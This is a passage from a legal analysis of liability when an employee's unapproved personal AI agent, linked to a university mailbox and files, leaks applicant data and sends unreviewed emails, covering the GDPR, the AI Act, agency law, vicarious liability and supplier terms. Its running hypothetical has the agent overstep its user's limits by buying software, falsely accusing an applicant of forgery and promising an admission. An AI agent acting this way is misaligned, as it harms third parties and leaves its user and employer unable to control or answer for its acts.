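A controller must report a breach to its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. Applications that mention a disability or an illness could well reach that level. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend the deadline to 96 hours and to require reports only for high risks.)

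The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the leak. In separate guidelines on breaches, the European Data Protection Board treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the agent posts the summary in January and a colleague reports it to the university in March, the 72 hours start in March, perhaps after a short investigation.

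It is less clear when the university becomes aware of the breach if the officer opens the channel on the evening of the post, sees 400 applicants summarised there, and tells nobody. The university could reasonably argue that it becomes aware only when the news reaches someone whose job is to deal with it. A regulator could reply that an institution knows things only through its staff, and that the officer was the person handling these files. The text of the GDPR does not settle this. The cautious course is to count from the moment the officer realised, report at once, and give reasons for the delay, which the GDPR allows for late reports. The university can also send details in stages, which helps when only the officer or the supplier can find out what the agent did.

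Not knowing about a breach can, at best, excuse only a missed notification deadline. Controllers should have measures in place to detect breaches, and a university that has never checked which apps its staff have connected may struggle to show that its security was adequate. However, national law limits how closely it may monitor staff.

Authorities already receive reports of breaches involving chatbots. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), saw more breaches from the use of AI chatbots at work and told organisations to put policies in place. In one case the AP described in 2024, an employee of a GP practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules, and the practice still reported the breach as its own.

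### What regulators have said about agents

According to PPCLand, the AP also warned users and organisations on 12 February 2026 not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data, including employee records and identity documents. It cited findings that about a fifth of OpenClaw's plug-ins contained malware, and said that running the software on one's own computer does not make it safe. It also asked parents to check whether their children had installed such an agent at home.

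This warning applies to agents that staff install themselves, because the AP addressed individual users as well as organisations. An officer who put OpenClaw on a laptop with a copy of the applicants' folder would be going against the AP's advice. The AP holds both users and organisations to the GDPR, but the warning does not divide responsibility between an employer and an employee who acts without permission.

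The AEPD published its guide in the same month. The guide is mainly for organisations that have decided to use agents, and it does not cover use at home. But the AEPD also worries that unqualified users, dazzled by how easy the tools are to set up, will deploy agents outside their organisation's policies. It calls this "BYOAgentic", for "Build Your Own Agentic", after the older "bring your own device". The term fits an employee who assembles an agent from ready-made parts better than one who buys a subscription, but the concern is much the same.

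The AEPD warns organisations against blaming only the user or the person supervising the agent when the problem lies in how the organisation designed or governed the work. Users can be given clear responsibilities, but these don't replace the controller's own diligence. The warning concerns agents that an organisation uses for its own processing, so it does not directly cover an agent that the organisation never chose. It could still count against a university that blamed everything on the officer.

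Under the guide's "Rule of 2", an agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision: take in unchecked material, reach sensitive information and act automatically. The AEPD's example of a setup to forbid is an agent that receives unchecked emails, has unrestricted access to sensitive data and answers by itself. The officer's agent fails the same test because it reads strangers' emails, opens applicants' files and posts to a channel. By late October the AEPD was also advising users to limit what their agents can access and do, advice that Hennis (2026) sums up in the title *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*.

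*Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) 2026 report on agentic AI, says that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information and cannot blame the agent. The part closest to the admissions office's situation concerns employees who try out agents in their daily work and may "quickly end up processing personal information in various unanticipated ways".

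But the ICO is describing organisations that *encourage* their staff to experiment. It also mentions "shadow" agents and short-lived ones that someone starts for a single task and then removes, but it doesn't explain who answers for them if the employer never agreed to their use. For personal assistants, it concentrates on suppliers, which it expects to build in good governance before they sell an agent because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern one. An admissions officer with a private subscription is both an employee and a member of the public, and the ICO does not deal with that combination.

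### The AI Act and "under its authority"

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems themselves, also assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is part of a "personal non-professional activity". The officer's use is professional, so the exception does not apply. The wording allows either the officer or the university to be the deployer.

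The argument for holding the officer responsible is that authority over a system implies a decision to use it. The European Commission took roughly this view in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, linking authority to responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used. The officer, not the university, made both decisions, and the definition includes individuals. Oddly, this gives a single employee duties that legislators wrote mostly with organisations in mind.

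The argument for treating the university as the deployer is that institutions can act only through people. The officer used the agent for the university's work, under its authority and with access it had granted. If formal approval were necessary, an institution could avoid being the deployer by deliberately not finding out what its staff were using.

If the university doesn't know about the agent, the first reading fits the wording better. That reading becomes much less convincing once a manager finds out and lets the officer keep using the agent, because allowing the use is also a decision about it.

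The EU AI Act matters little while an agent only summarises files. Aerdts, the state secretary responsible, explained how the Act applies to AI assistants in a reply to the Dutch parliament (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, 2026). The strict rules are for high-risk uses, such as an assistant that assesses students. If an agent can send emails by itself, its provider must make sure that recipients know they are dealing with an AI system. Makers of the most capable underlying models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Aerdts also acknowledged that it can become unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does, and urged people to keep experimental agents such as OpenClaw away from confidential data. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) wants the EU to clarify that the Act covers such agents.

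The definition would matter more if the officer asked the agent to rank the applicants. The Act classes systems that determine admission to education as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, they will impose duties on deployers in addition to the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

The Act also covers *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff and others who used AI on their behalf were sufficiently AI literate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this obligation and have the Commission and national governments encourage literacy instead. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to lighten the Act's burdens, changed the article in July 2026, so a university policy that still quotes the 2025 wording is out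 of date.

A university would be unwise to cut its training because of that change. The European Data Protection Board counts training and informing employees among the measures a controller should take under the GDPR, whether or not the controller is a deployer under the AI Act. If the officer's case came to court, the university would want to show that it had taken other measures as well as telling the officer not to connect an outside agent to the applicants' folder.

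## When an agent's messages and acts are charged to the user or the institution

Besides leaking data, an agent that can send mail from a work account can make deals and promises and write untrue things about people. Data protection law settles little about these deals, promises and statements, so anyone they harm mostly has to rely on the older law of contracts and civil wrongs.

Suppose the admissions officer lets the agent answer routine mail, and in one week it sends three emails that the officer never sees. It accepts a company's offer of interview-scheduling software for $12,000 a year. It tells a school that an applicant forged a certificate, when the applicant had reported somebody else's forgery. It promises a place to an applicant whom the university meant to reject. All three emails come from the officer's work address and end with the officer's name and job title.

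The agent cannot be held legally responsible for what it sends or does, because the law does not recognise it as a person who can owe money or appear in court. *Attribution* is the legal step that treats an act done by software as the act of a particular person or body. Here that could be the officer or the university, and which one may vary from email to email.

### Accepting the company's offer

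In the United States, the main rules on contracts made by software are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Nearly every state has enacted it, largely to stop people from escaping a contract just because it was electronic. Under Section 9 in the Massachusetts version, *Attribution of electronic signature; effect*, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone may prove this in any manner, for example by showing that a login or other security procedure worked.

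That is nearly circular, but the drafters' official comments are more helpful. Under these comments, what a person's "electronic agent" does counts as the person's own act, as when a computer orders stock because supplies are low. The drafters considered an electronic agent a tool, and whoever uses a tool responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might learn and devise new instructions for themselves, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if such programs were developed.

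Under section 14, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. The officer therefore can't avoid liability for the $12,000 just by proving that they never read the email. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. That reasoning fits the stock-ordering computer, because somebody chose the product and the quantity. An instruction to deal with routine mail is weak evidence of an intention to buy software, though a court may well think that a person who hands over a mailbox to an agent accepts the risk of such a purchase.

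UETA's relief for mistakes also favours the other side. If an employee of the software company mistypes a price while dealing with the agent, and the agent offers no chance to correct it, the employee may be able to withdraw if they act promptly. The officer has no such right when the agent makes the mistake, and would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

None of this settles whether the "person" is the officer or the university. In another of the drafters' examples, an employee with authority types the employer's name on a purchase order, which makes the order the employer's. Under UETA, nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming the machine, but a court must still decide whether the officer had authority. England has no counterpart to section 14, but its courts reached a similar position on machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), nobody doubted that the contracts made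 through a car park's automatic ticket machine were the car park's own.

### The clause that Wharton quotes

The *Agentic AI Guidelines* from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, read more into UETA. They assume that users are accountable for any action an agent takes on their behalf, and base this partly on a clause they attribute to UETA.

The clause is from the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, not UETA. It matches section 7001(h) word for word, under the U.S. Code title *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, while UETA's rules on electronic agents are worded quite differently. The phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" in Wharton's quotation also suggests a federal source, because it describes the trade that Congress has power to regulate, and a state would have little reason to limit its own contract law that way.

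The mix-up matters because the clause does not support Wharton's conclusion. Under the clause, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Some other rule must first settle whose act it was. The software company could use the clause against a university that objects that "a robot wrote it", but not to show whether the university or the officer owes the money. E-SIGN also leaves people's other legal rights and obligations unchanged, apart from requirements that something be in writing, signed or on paper.

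Section 9 of the real UETA would have supported Wharton's argument better, because its comments treat an electronic agent's acts as its user's. But if the user is an employee with authority, the same comments suggest that the acts are the employer's, the opposite of what Wharton wants to establish. Neither statute determines who is liable for a wrong such as a false accusation.

Wharton can hold its staff to account for their agents without a statute, because an employer can set that rule itself, much as the guidelines also set rules on which systems an agent may access. The rule applies only between the university and the officer. The software company never agreed to it and can ignore it when deciding whom to sue.

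### Why an outsider may rely on a work address

Lawyers call the rules on when one person can bind another "agency law". Its "agents" are people, such as a sales manager who signs for a company, so "representative" is a clearer word for them here. The person or body they act for is the *principal*.

A representative has *actual authority* if the principal has expressly or implicitly allowed them to act. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, applies the American tests to software. A user's commands, settings and permission toggles could be evidence of express authority, and regularly letting the agent do a type of task without stepping in could be evidence of implied authority. An admissions officer who has let the agent reply to suppliers for two months has probably authorised it to continue. But the officer can't give the agent authority they don't have, and few universities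 let admissions officers buy software for $12,000.

The company's better argument is *apparent authority*. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), this exists where the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative has authority. Representatives can't create apparent authority by claiming to have authority, and an agent's confident email can't create it either.

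English law has much the same rule. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director acted as managing director although the company had never appointed one. The board knew and did nothing, so the company had to pay the architects the director had hired. If a university's managers know that an officer's agent is dealing with suppliers and let it continue, the university would find it hard to deny responsibility for those dealings.

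Even if the university doesn't know about the agent, it gave the officer a title and an official address. From these an outsider can reasonably infer that the email comes from the officer, and that the officer may do what admissions officers usually do. Thomson Geer's *The rise of the machines*, which discusses Australian law, adds that people dealing with an AI agent may reasonably take it for a human with authority. If the email gives no hint of an agent, it shouldn't matter much that software composed it.

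The university's strongest reply is that admissions officers do not usually buy software. The company had reason to be suspicious if it had always dealt with the university's purchasing office before, if the university's published terms require a purchase order, or if the email said that an AI assistant had sent it without review. Public universities may have a further defence, as American courts are often reluctant to hold public bodies to agreements made by someone who only appeared to have authority. But the company's case would be much better if the officer had bought smaller tools this way and the university had always paid.

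The university also has to object promptly. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes *ratification*, in which a principal authorizes an act by approving it afterward. A university that learns of the contract and then uses the new software to schedule its interviews will find it hard to refuse to pay.

If the university disowns the contract, the company can seek compensation from the officer. In the United States and England, someone who claims to act for a principal normally guarantees that they have the authority to do so, and must compensate an outsider who relied on that guarantee and suffered a loss as a result. Because UETA treats the AI agent as the officer's tool, the officer is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that they never saw the email and so guaranteed nothing.

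### The promised place, and Moffatt v Air Canada

The applicant who was promised a place has a stronger case than the software company, because people expect an admissions officer to tell applicants whether they have a place. In *Moran v University College Salford* (1993), an English college sent an applicant an unconditional offer by clerical mistake. The Court of Appeal thought the applicant had a good case that accepting the offer had created a contract, but it would not order the college to provide the place.

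A university in Leeds could still argue that the agent's promise doesn't bind it if the applicant knew the promise was wrong, for instance because a formal rejection had arrived that morning. That argument might also succeed if the university had told all applicants that only offers made through UCAS, the national application service, are valid. A disclaimer buried on a web page would help it less.

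The best-known ruling on a promise made by AI is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral, the airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

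In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024) and held that the chatbot was "just a part of" the airline's website.

Air Canada had formally deployed its chatbot, whereas the university never chose the officer's agent and could truthfully say that the agent isn't part of any system it runs. But the applicant can't see this difference. Moffatt saw an official website and the applicant saw an official email address, and neither could tell what was behind it.

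A negligence claim is harder to make against the university than against Air Canada, which could have checked what its chatbot told people. The university could hardly check the accuracy of a program it had never heard of. The applicant would do better to argue that the officer was careless and that the university is liable for that carelessness. *Moffatt* does not bind courts in England or the United States, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases on automated tools.

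### The false accusation

The agent's email to the school accuses an innocent applicant of forgery. AI systems have made this kind of mistake before. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) recounts how Microsoft's Copilot said that a journalist called Bernklau had committed crimes that Bernklau had reported on. To sue for libel in England, the applicant would have to prove that somebody published the statement, that it referred to the applicant, and that it caused serious harm to their reputation. An email to a single school is enough for publication, and losing the school's support could well be serious.

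It is less clear who published the message. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that prepares statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed this in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, released in July 2026 according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, but they will probably take it seriously.

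Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the Taskforce would treat someone as a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. This is more likely if they reviewed the AI's output first, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. The officer did neither, so the applicant would have to argue that letting an agent send mail unchecked amounts to authorising what it sends. That argument seems reasonable, but no English court has ruled on it.

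On this approach, an admissions officer who reads and approves the email is easier to sue for libel than one who lets the agent send it unread. This gives officers an incentive not to read their agent's mail, but they should still read it. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the Taskforce also considers a careless user of AI likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and failing to check an accusation of forgery is very careless.

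A California statute prevents a defendant from arguing simply that the AI acted on its own. Baker McKenzie reads it as rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. The applicant would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

### When the university answers for the officer

The officer may have little money, so the applicant will probably want to sue the university too. *Vicarious liability* is an employer's liability to outsiders for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. It applies even if the employer was not at fault, whereas a data controller is liable for breaching its own duties.

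According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a person and cannot itself commit a wrong. But an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent misuse of one. The applicant therefore has to show that the officer did something wrong. If the officer took proper care and the agent did something nobody could have foreseen, there may be nothing for the university to be vicariously liable for. (Some duties are stricter. A hospital that must treat its patients safely is likely to be liable for harm done by an AI even if it was not negligent in allowing its use.)

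The claimant must also connect the wrong with the employee's job. The leading English case is *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), decided by the UK Supreme Court. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at Morrisons, held a grudge after receiving a warning for minor misconduct in July 2013. That November, Morrisons gave him the job of sending his colleagues' payroll data to its external auditors. He did so but kept a copy, which he uploaded to a public file-sharing site early in 2014 and then sent anonymously to three newspapers.

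Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the leak was so closely connected with what Morrisons had authorised Skelton to do that Skelton could fairly be regarded as acting in the ordinary course of employment. Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data to the auditors, not to publish them. The job gave Skelton the opportunity to leak the data, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable. The court also considered it "highly material" whether Skelton was acting on the employer's business or for purely personal reasons, and Skelton was pursuing a vendetta.

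The officer's purpose differed from Skelton's, and that matters much more than the similarities the university's lawyers would stress. Both had legitimate access to a large file about other people, and both sent it somewhere their employer had never authorised. But employers rarely authorise anyone to commit a wrong, so vicarious liability would hardly exist if a lack of authorisation were enough to defeat it. According to a summary of the judgment by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, the law distinguishes employees who further the employer's business "however misguidedly" from those on a "frolic" of their own. An officer who uses an unapproved agent to get through the admissions mail fits the first description almost exactly.

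A ban on personal agents would not necessarily change this. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a milkman had, like the officer, brought an unauthorised helper to work. His dairy had forbidden its milkmen to let children help on their rounds, but he let a boy help and injured him by driving carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the dairy liable because the milkman was still delivering its milk, though in a way it had forbidden.

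The university would therefore probably be liable for the false accusation, if the officer committed a wrong by letting the agent send it, because writing to schools about applicants is part of the officer's job. It has a somewhat better defence for the summary posted to the private chat channel, because posting it there has less to do with running admissions. If the officer used the agent to find babysitters among the applicants, the case would look much more like Skelton's.

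Academic critics of *Morrison* object to giving motive so much weight, and would prefer an objective test of how the wrong was connected with the job. The university would probably not escape liability under that test, because answering admissions mail is closely connected with an admissions job whatever the officer's motive. Purpose also matters in American law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, employees act outside the scope of their employment when they follow an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

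The Supreme Court also said, although it did not need to decide the point, that an employer can be vicariously liable even where the employee is the data controller, because the Data Protection Act 1998 did not exclude such liability. The same reasoning probably applies to current UK data protection law. A university in Leeds that persuades a court to treat the officer as the controller may therefore still be liable, provided the officer was doing the university's work.

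### What the courts have decided about personal agents

No published ruling appears to settle whether the user or the institution is responsible for a message that a personal agent sent from a work account. Mishcon de Reya says it "remains to be seen" how English law will react when claims over AI harms reach the courts.

The nearest American case, *Amazon v Perplexity*, concerns access by an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) discuss the preliminary injunction and see a standard forming under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. If courts applied the same idea to a university's mail system, the officer's consent alone might not make the agent's access lawful. That would still not establish who has to pay for the scheduling software.

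In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California refused to dismiss a claim that Workday, which sells AI screening tools, had acted as the legal agent of the employers that used them. The alleged agent was the company, which can be sued, and not its software. The employers had chosen Workday, as Air Canada had chosen its chatbot.

### Should agency law apply to the software itself?

Because there are so few rulings, most of the argument has taken place in academic papers. The drafters of UETA treated software as a tool, but several scholars think agency law's rules for human representatives are a better guide to programs that exercise discretion. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) makes this case at length. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that lawyers and computer scientists both have to deal with instructions that can't cover everything, so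 the agent has to fill the gaps as its principal would wish. They think computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with.

Suppose the officer had told the agent never to accept an offer, and it accepted one anyway. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the purchase is still the officer's act, much as a driver is responsible for a car they failed to control. If the law treats it like a human representative, the agent had no actual authority, and the company would have to rely on apparent authority, which would fail if the company knew about the instruction. In most other cases the company would probably be in the same position under either treatment, because it doesn't know what the officer typed.

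The analogy to a human representative is weaker after something has gone wrong, because a person who oversteps can lose a job or pay damages and an AI agent can't. *Governing AI Agents*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, argues that agency law helps identify problems such as hidden information and disloyalty, but that the usual remedies, including incentives and monitoring, have limits. *AI agent agency* (2026) argues more broadly that agency law can't straightforwardly make AI do what people want, because the legal and technical relationships have different structures.

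Another objection is that too many parties may control an agent. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that agency law divides relationships into pairs of principal and agent, whereas trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that secretly configures a shopping agent to favour retailers who share their revenue. If the officer's agent had picked the scheduling software for a similar reason, it would be odd to call it the officer's loyal representative.

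Stanford Law School suggests making the company that supplies the AI agent the customer's legal agent. The customer's legal agent could then owe duties, which software can't. But the supplier would represent the officer, and the university would still not be a party to the arrangement.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues more simply, and without relying on legal doctrine, that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, because anyone who accepts a service they could have refused is responsible for that choice. This fits the officer well. Taken literally, though, it would also make the applicant responsible for believing the email about the place, and apparent authority exists to protect people who reasonably believe such things.

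All these theories connect an agent to its user better than to an employer who does not know about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) does consider that employer. It describes a "legal attribution gap", in which technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid. Blycha and colleagues argue that the use of unapproved agents is now so widespread that company directors ought to know it can cause harm, whether or not they know of it in their own company. A university's governors could face a similar argument, although the paper mainly cites the duties of company directors in Australia, Britain and the United States.

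They propose a register that ties every agent to a legal person, with organisations admitting only registered agents. This might help with outside agents that identify themselves. But the officer's agent uses the officer's own login, so the university would first have to notice that it was there.

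## How loss is divided between employee, employer and supplier

Suppose the university has paid the 400 applicants €200 each in compensation for the leaked summary, or €80,000 in all. It might try to recover the money from the officer who connected the agent, the company that supplied it, or its own insurer. Employment law in much of Europe protects staff from most claims of this kind, even though there would have been no agent without the officer, and the supplier's terms protect the supplier.

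### Germany's scale of carelessness

In Germany, how much of a loss an employee owes the employer depends on how careless the employee was. The lawyer Dimartino explains that an employee pays nothing for the slightest negligence and normally shares the loss with the employer for medium negligence. A grossly negligent employee normally bears the whole loss, though a court can reduce the amount. An employee who causes damage intentionally generally pays in full, but must have intended the damage as well as the breach of duty. If an officer knowingly ignores a ban on personal agents but doesn't mean to leak anything, a court is therefore likely to find gross negligence at most.

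Even a grossly negligent employee may have to pay for only a small part of the damage. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court ruled on a cleaner who earned €320 a month at a medical practice. One Sunday, while visiting a colleague who lived upstairs, she heard an alarm from the practice's MRI scanner and went in to silence it. She pressed a red button marked "magnet stop", which was behind a transparent cover, and this released the helium that cooled the magnet. Repairs and lost use came to about €49,000. The court found her grossly negligent because she knew that nobody had shown her how to use the machine, but it made her pay only €3,840, a year's wages.

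The court applied the scale even though it was her day off and the scanner was not part of her job. She needed only to be acting in the employer's interest, in a way that was not wildly unusual. By that standard, the scale very probably also covers an officer who uses an agent in the evening to keep up with applications.

There is no fixed cap, but Dimartino reports that the lower courts often start from about one month's gross pay for medium negligence and three months' for gross negligence, and must then justify the figure in each case. For an officer earning €3,500 a month, that would suggest €3,500 of the €80,000 for medium negligence and €10,500 for gross negligence. The university's own failings can reduce the amount further. Haufe, a legal publisher, summarises a Federal Labour Court ruling that poor organisation can count as the employer's share of the fault if it helped cause the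 damage. Leaving the consent screen open to any outside application might well qualify.

The university has one good argument for making the officer pay a larger share. MTH Partner's *Employee liability for negligent destruction of equipment* justifies protecting employees on the grounds that the employer determines the working environment and equipment. Here the officer chose the equipment personally, and the university never saw it. But the university did choose the mail system and its settings, so the argument probably affects how much the officer pays rather than whether the scale applies.

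A contract or policy can't remove this protection, because employers can depart from the rules only in the employee's favour, as Haufe explains. Municipal employees under the main collective agreement are even better protected, because they pay only for intent or gross negligence. Most state universities work under a parallel agreement that refers to the civil service rules, which have the same threshold. If an applicant sues the officer personally, the protection also lets the officer ask the employer to cover the share the employer would have had to bear.

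### France, England and the United States

French law is stricter with employers. An employee in the private sector owes the employer money only for *faute lourde*, a very serious fault that requires an intention to harm the employer. Doing something that turns out to be harmful is not enough, and an officer trying to get through the admissions mail has no such intention. CMS's *La faute lourde* gives the example of a sales manager who lured away clients and suppliers, diverted deals in progress and siphoned off commissions, causing a loss that the company put at €1.3 million.

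French employers can't get around the rule by contract either. *Responsabilité pécuniaire du salarié envers l'entreprise* (2009) reports a 2009 ruling that an employer could not use a contract clause to make an employee repay the insurance excess after an accident in a company vehicle, because the employee had not committed a *faute lourde*.

Most French universities are public, and different rules apply to their officials. These rules distinguish a fault of the service, for which the administration is liable, from an official's personal fault. *Détermination de la charge de la dette* (2021) explains that the two can overlap and that each side may have claims against the other. The administration can therefore sue an official for a personal fault, but it might choose not to. One ministry told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it had brought no such claims against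 its staff in 2006 or 2007.

English law looks much harsher on paper. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly ran over a colleague, and the House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse the employer for the compensation paid to the colleague. The employer's insurer was behind the claim, and the result caused such an outcry that insurers agreed among themselves not to bring similar claims against employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The rule still exists, so a university in Leeds could in theory rely on it.

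In most American states, too, an employer that has paid for an employee's negligence can in principle sue the employee, but rarely does because few employees could pay. In California, by contrast, section 2802 of the Labor Code requires employers to indemnify employees for necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing their jobs, and section 2804 voids any agreement to give up that right. If an applicant won damages from the officer personally, the officer could try to recover the money from the university.

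The university would argue, perhaps successfully, that the loss was not "necessary", because nobody needs an unapproved agent to answer mail. Californian employers also have some recourse under the Labor Code, which makes employees liable to them for "a culpable degree of negligence". A public university in California has less recourse, because state law generally lets it recover what it has paid only in narrow cases such as fraud, corruption or actual malice.

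The officer might also ask the university to refund the subscription. An institution should think before it pays, because approving the claim would make it awkward to argue later that nobody had approved the agent.

### Losing a job without owing money

The French Cour de cassation (2017) ruled on the case of a lorry driver who knowingly kept driving for about a month after his licence had lapsed for lack of a medical certificate. The company dismissed him for serious misconduct (*faute grave*). An appeal court in Lyon upheld the dismissal and ordered him to pay the company €2,500 for deliberately exposing it to extremely grave consequences. The Cour de cassation let the dismissal stand but cancelled the payment, because *faute grave* justifies dismissal but only *faute lourde* makes an employee liable to the employer.

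Likewise, if the university were French and had clearly banned personal agents, and the officer connected one to 400 applicants' files anyway, the university might be entitled to dismiss the officer but not to recover any of its loss from the officer.

Discipline doesn't depend on a loss. The university can warn an officer for connecting an agent that has never leaked anything, if the officer knew of a rule against it. In the United States, where most private employers can dismiss staff at will, firing the officer is far easier than collecting $80,000 from them. Dismissal may well cost the officer more than damages would, as the German officer above earns €42,000 a year and would owe perhaps €10,500 for gross negligence.

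### "Users remain responsible"

The difference between disciplining employees and making them pay for a loss matters for what institutions tell their staff. Agent Detector, a detection tool Canale and Soulis published in November 2026, shows users a notice when it finds an unapproved agent on their computers. An earlier version said users were responsible for whatever an agent did on their machines. Canale and Soulis removed that sentence because it "may misstate the law of some countries". They cite France, where an employee's liability to the employer is limited and the employer is liable to outsiders for what its employees do.

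They were right to remove it. Many policies contain something similar, including Wharton's guidelines, which hold users accountable for any action an agent takes for them. Such a rule is reasonable if it means that staff can't excuse a breach by blaming software. If it means that staff will pay for any loss the agent causes, it is wrong in France and mostly wrong in Germany, and in California it may conflict with a right that employees cannot sign away. It is also misleading about outsiders, who can often claim from the institution regardless of its policy.

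The sentence could also do practical harm. An officer who believes they personally owe €80,000 has a strong reason to delete the channel and say nothing, just when the university most needs to hear about the leak. Managers who believe the policy has moved the risk to staff have less reason to spend money preventing leaks.

Staff don't need a misleading exaggeration like this sentence to make them careful, because the current notice is blunt enough. It tells them to use only approved tools, never to share confidential data with an unapproved one, and to ask if they are unsure. Canale and Soulis still advise institutions to have their lawyers check it.

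Having users click "I accept" does little to strengthen the institution's position. The tool records the click under the user's identity, but Canale and Soulis point out that any program running as that user could write the same record. An agent on the officer's laptop could, in principle, accept the notice about itself.

### What the supplier's terms leave

If the officer can't pay, the next party to claim against is the supplier, whose terms usually limit its liability. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms for the United States made users responsible for their content and required them to check the output, with human review where appropriate. They capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for the actions its software took for them and capped liability at the greater of $100 and six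 months' payments. On a $20-a-month subscription, the officer could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

Suppliers revise these terms often, and the version in force at the time of the leak applies. In Europe, consumer law can also strike down unfair limits on liability, and both companies use different wording there. Anthropic's 2025 wording for European consumers ruled out commercial or business use, so an officer in Dublin may have broken the terms as soon as they connected the product to a work mailbox. Someone who buys a subscription for work may also not count as a consumer.

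OpenClaw's users can claim even less. The software is free and open source, and its MIT licence provides it "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes its authors' liability for any claim or damages. That seems fair for something people give away, but it means that if OpenClaw goes wrong on the officer's laptop, there is probably no company to claim against.

Business terms protect customers better than consumer terms, though less than many buyers assume. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business contracts also limit liability to roughly a year's fees, but the limit can be thousands of times higher for a university than for an officer because the university pays that much more. The suppliers also offer the data processing agreement that European law requires and promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but they don't generally promise to pay when an agent sends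 the wrong email. Business terms cover an officer's dot in the university's own ChatGPT workspace, while consumer terms cover the same officer's dot on a private Plus plan.

The university never accepted the consumer terms, so their liability cap does not bind it. But without a contract, the university would have to sue for negligence, and courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract or similarly close relationship.

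Article 82(5) of the GDPR may let the university recover part of any compensation from the supplier, even without a contract between them. A controller that has compensated people in full can reclaim a share from any other controller or processor involved in the same processing, in proportion to that party's responsibility. But a processor is responsible only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If the agent posted the summary exactly where the officer had told it to, the supplier may owe very little. The university would have a much better case if an attacker got in through a flaw that the supplier had known about for 75 days.

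The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not let makers exclude their liability by contract. It will rarely help recover losses caused by personal agents connected to work accounts, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed private data, but not for a privacy infringement alone or for data used professionally.

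### Staff who click "I agree"

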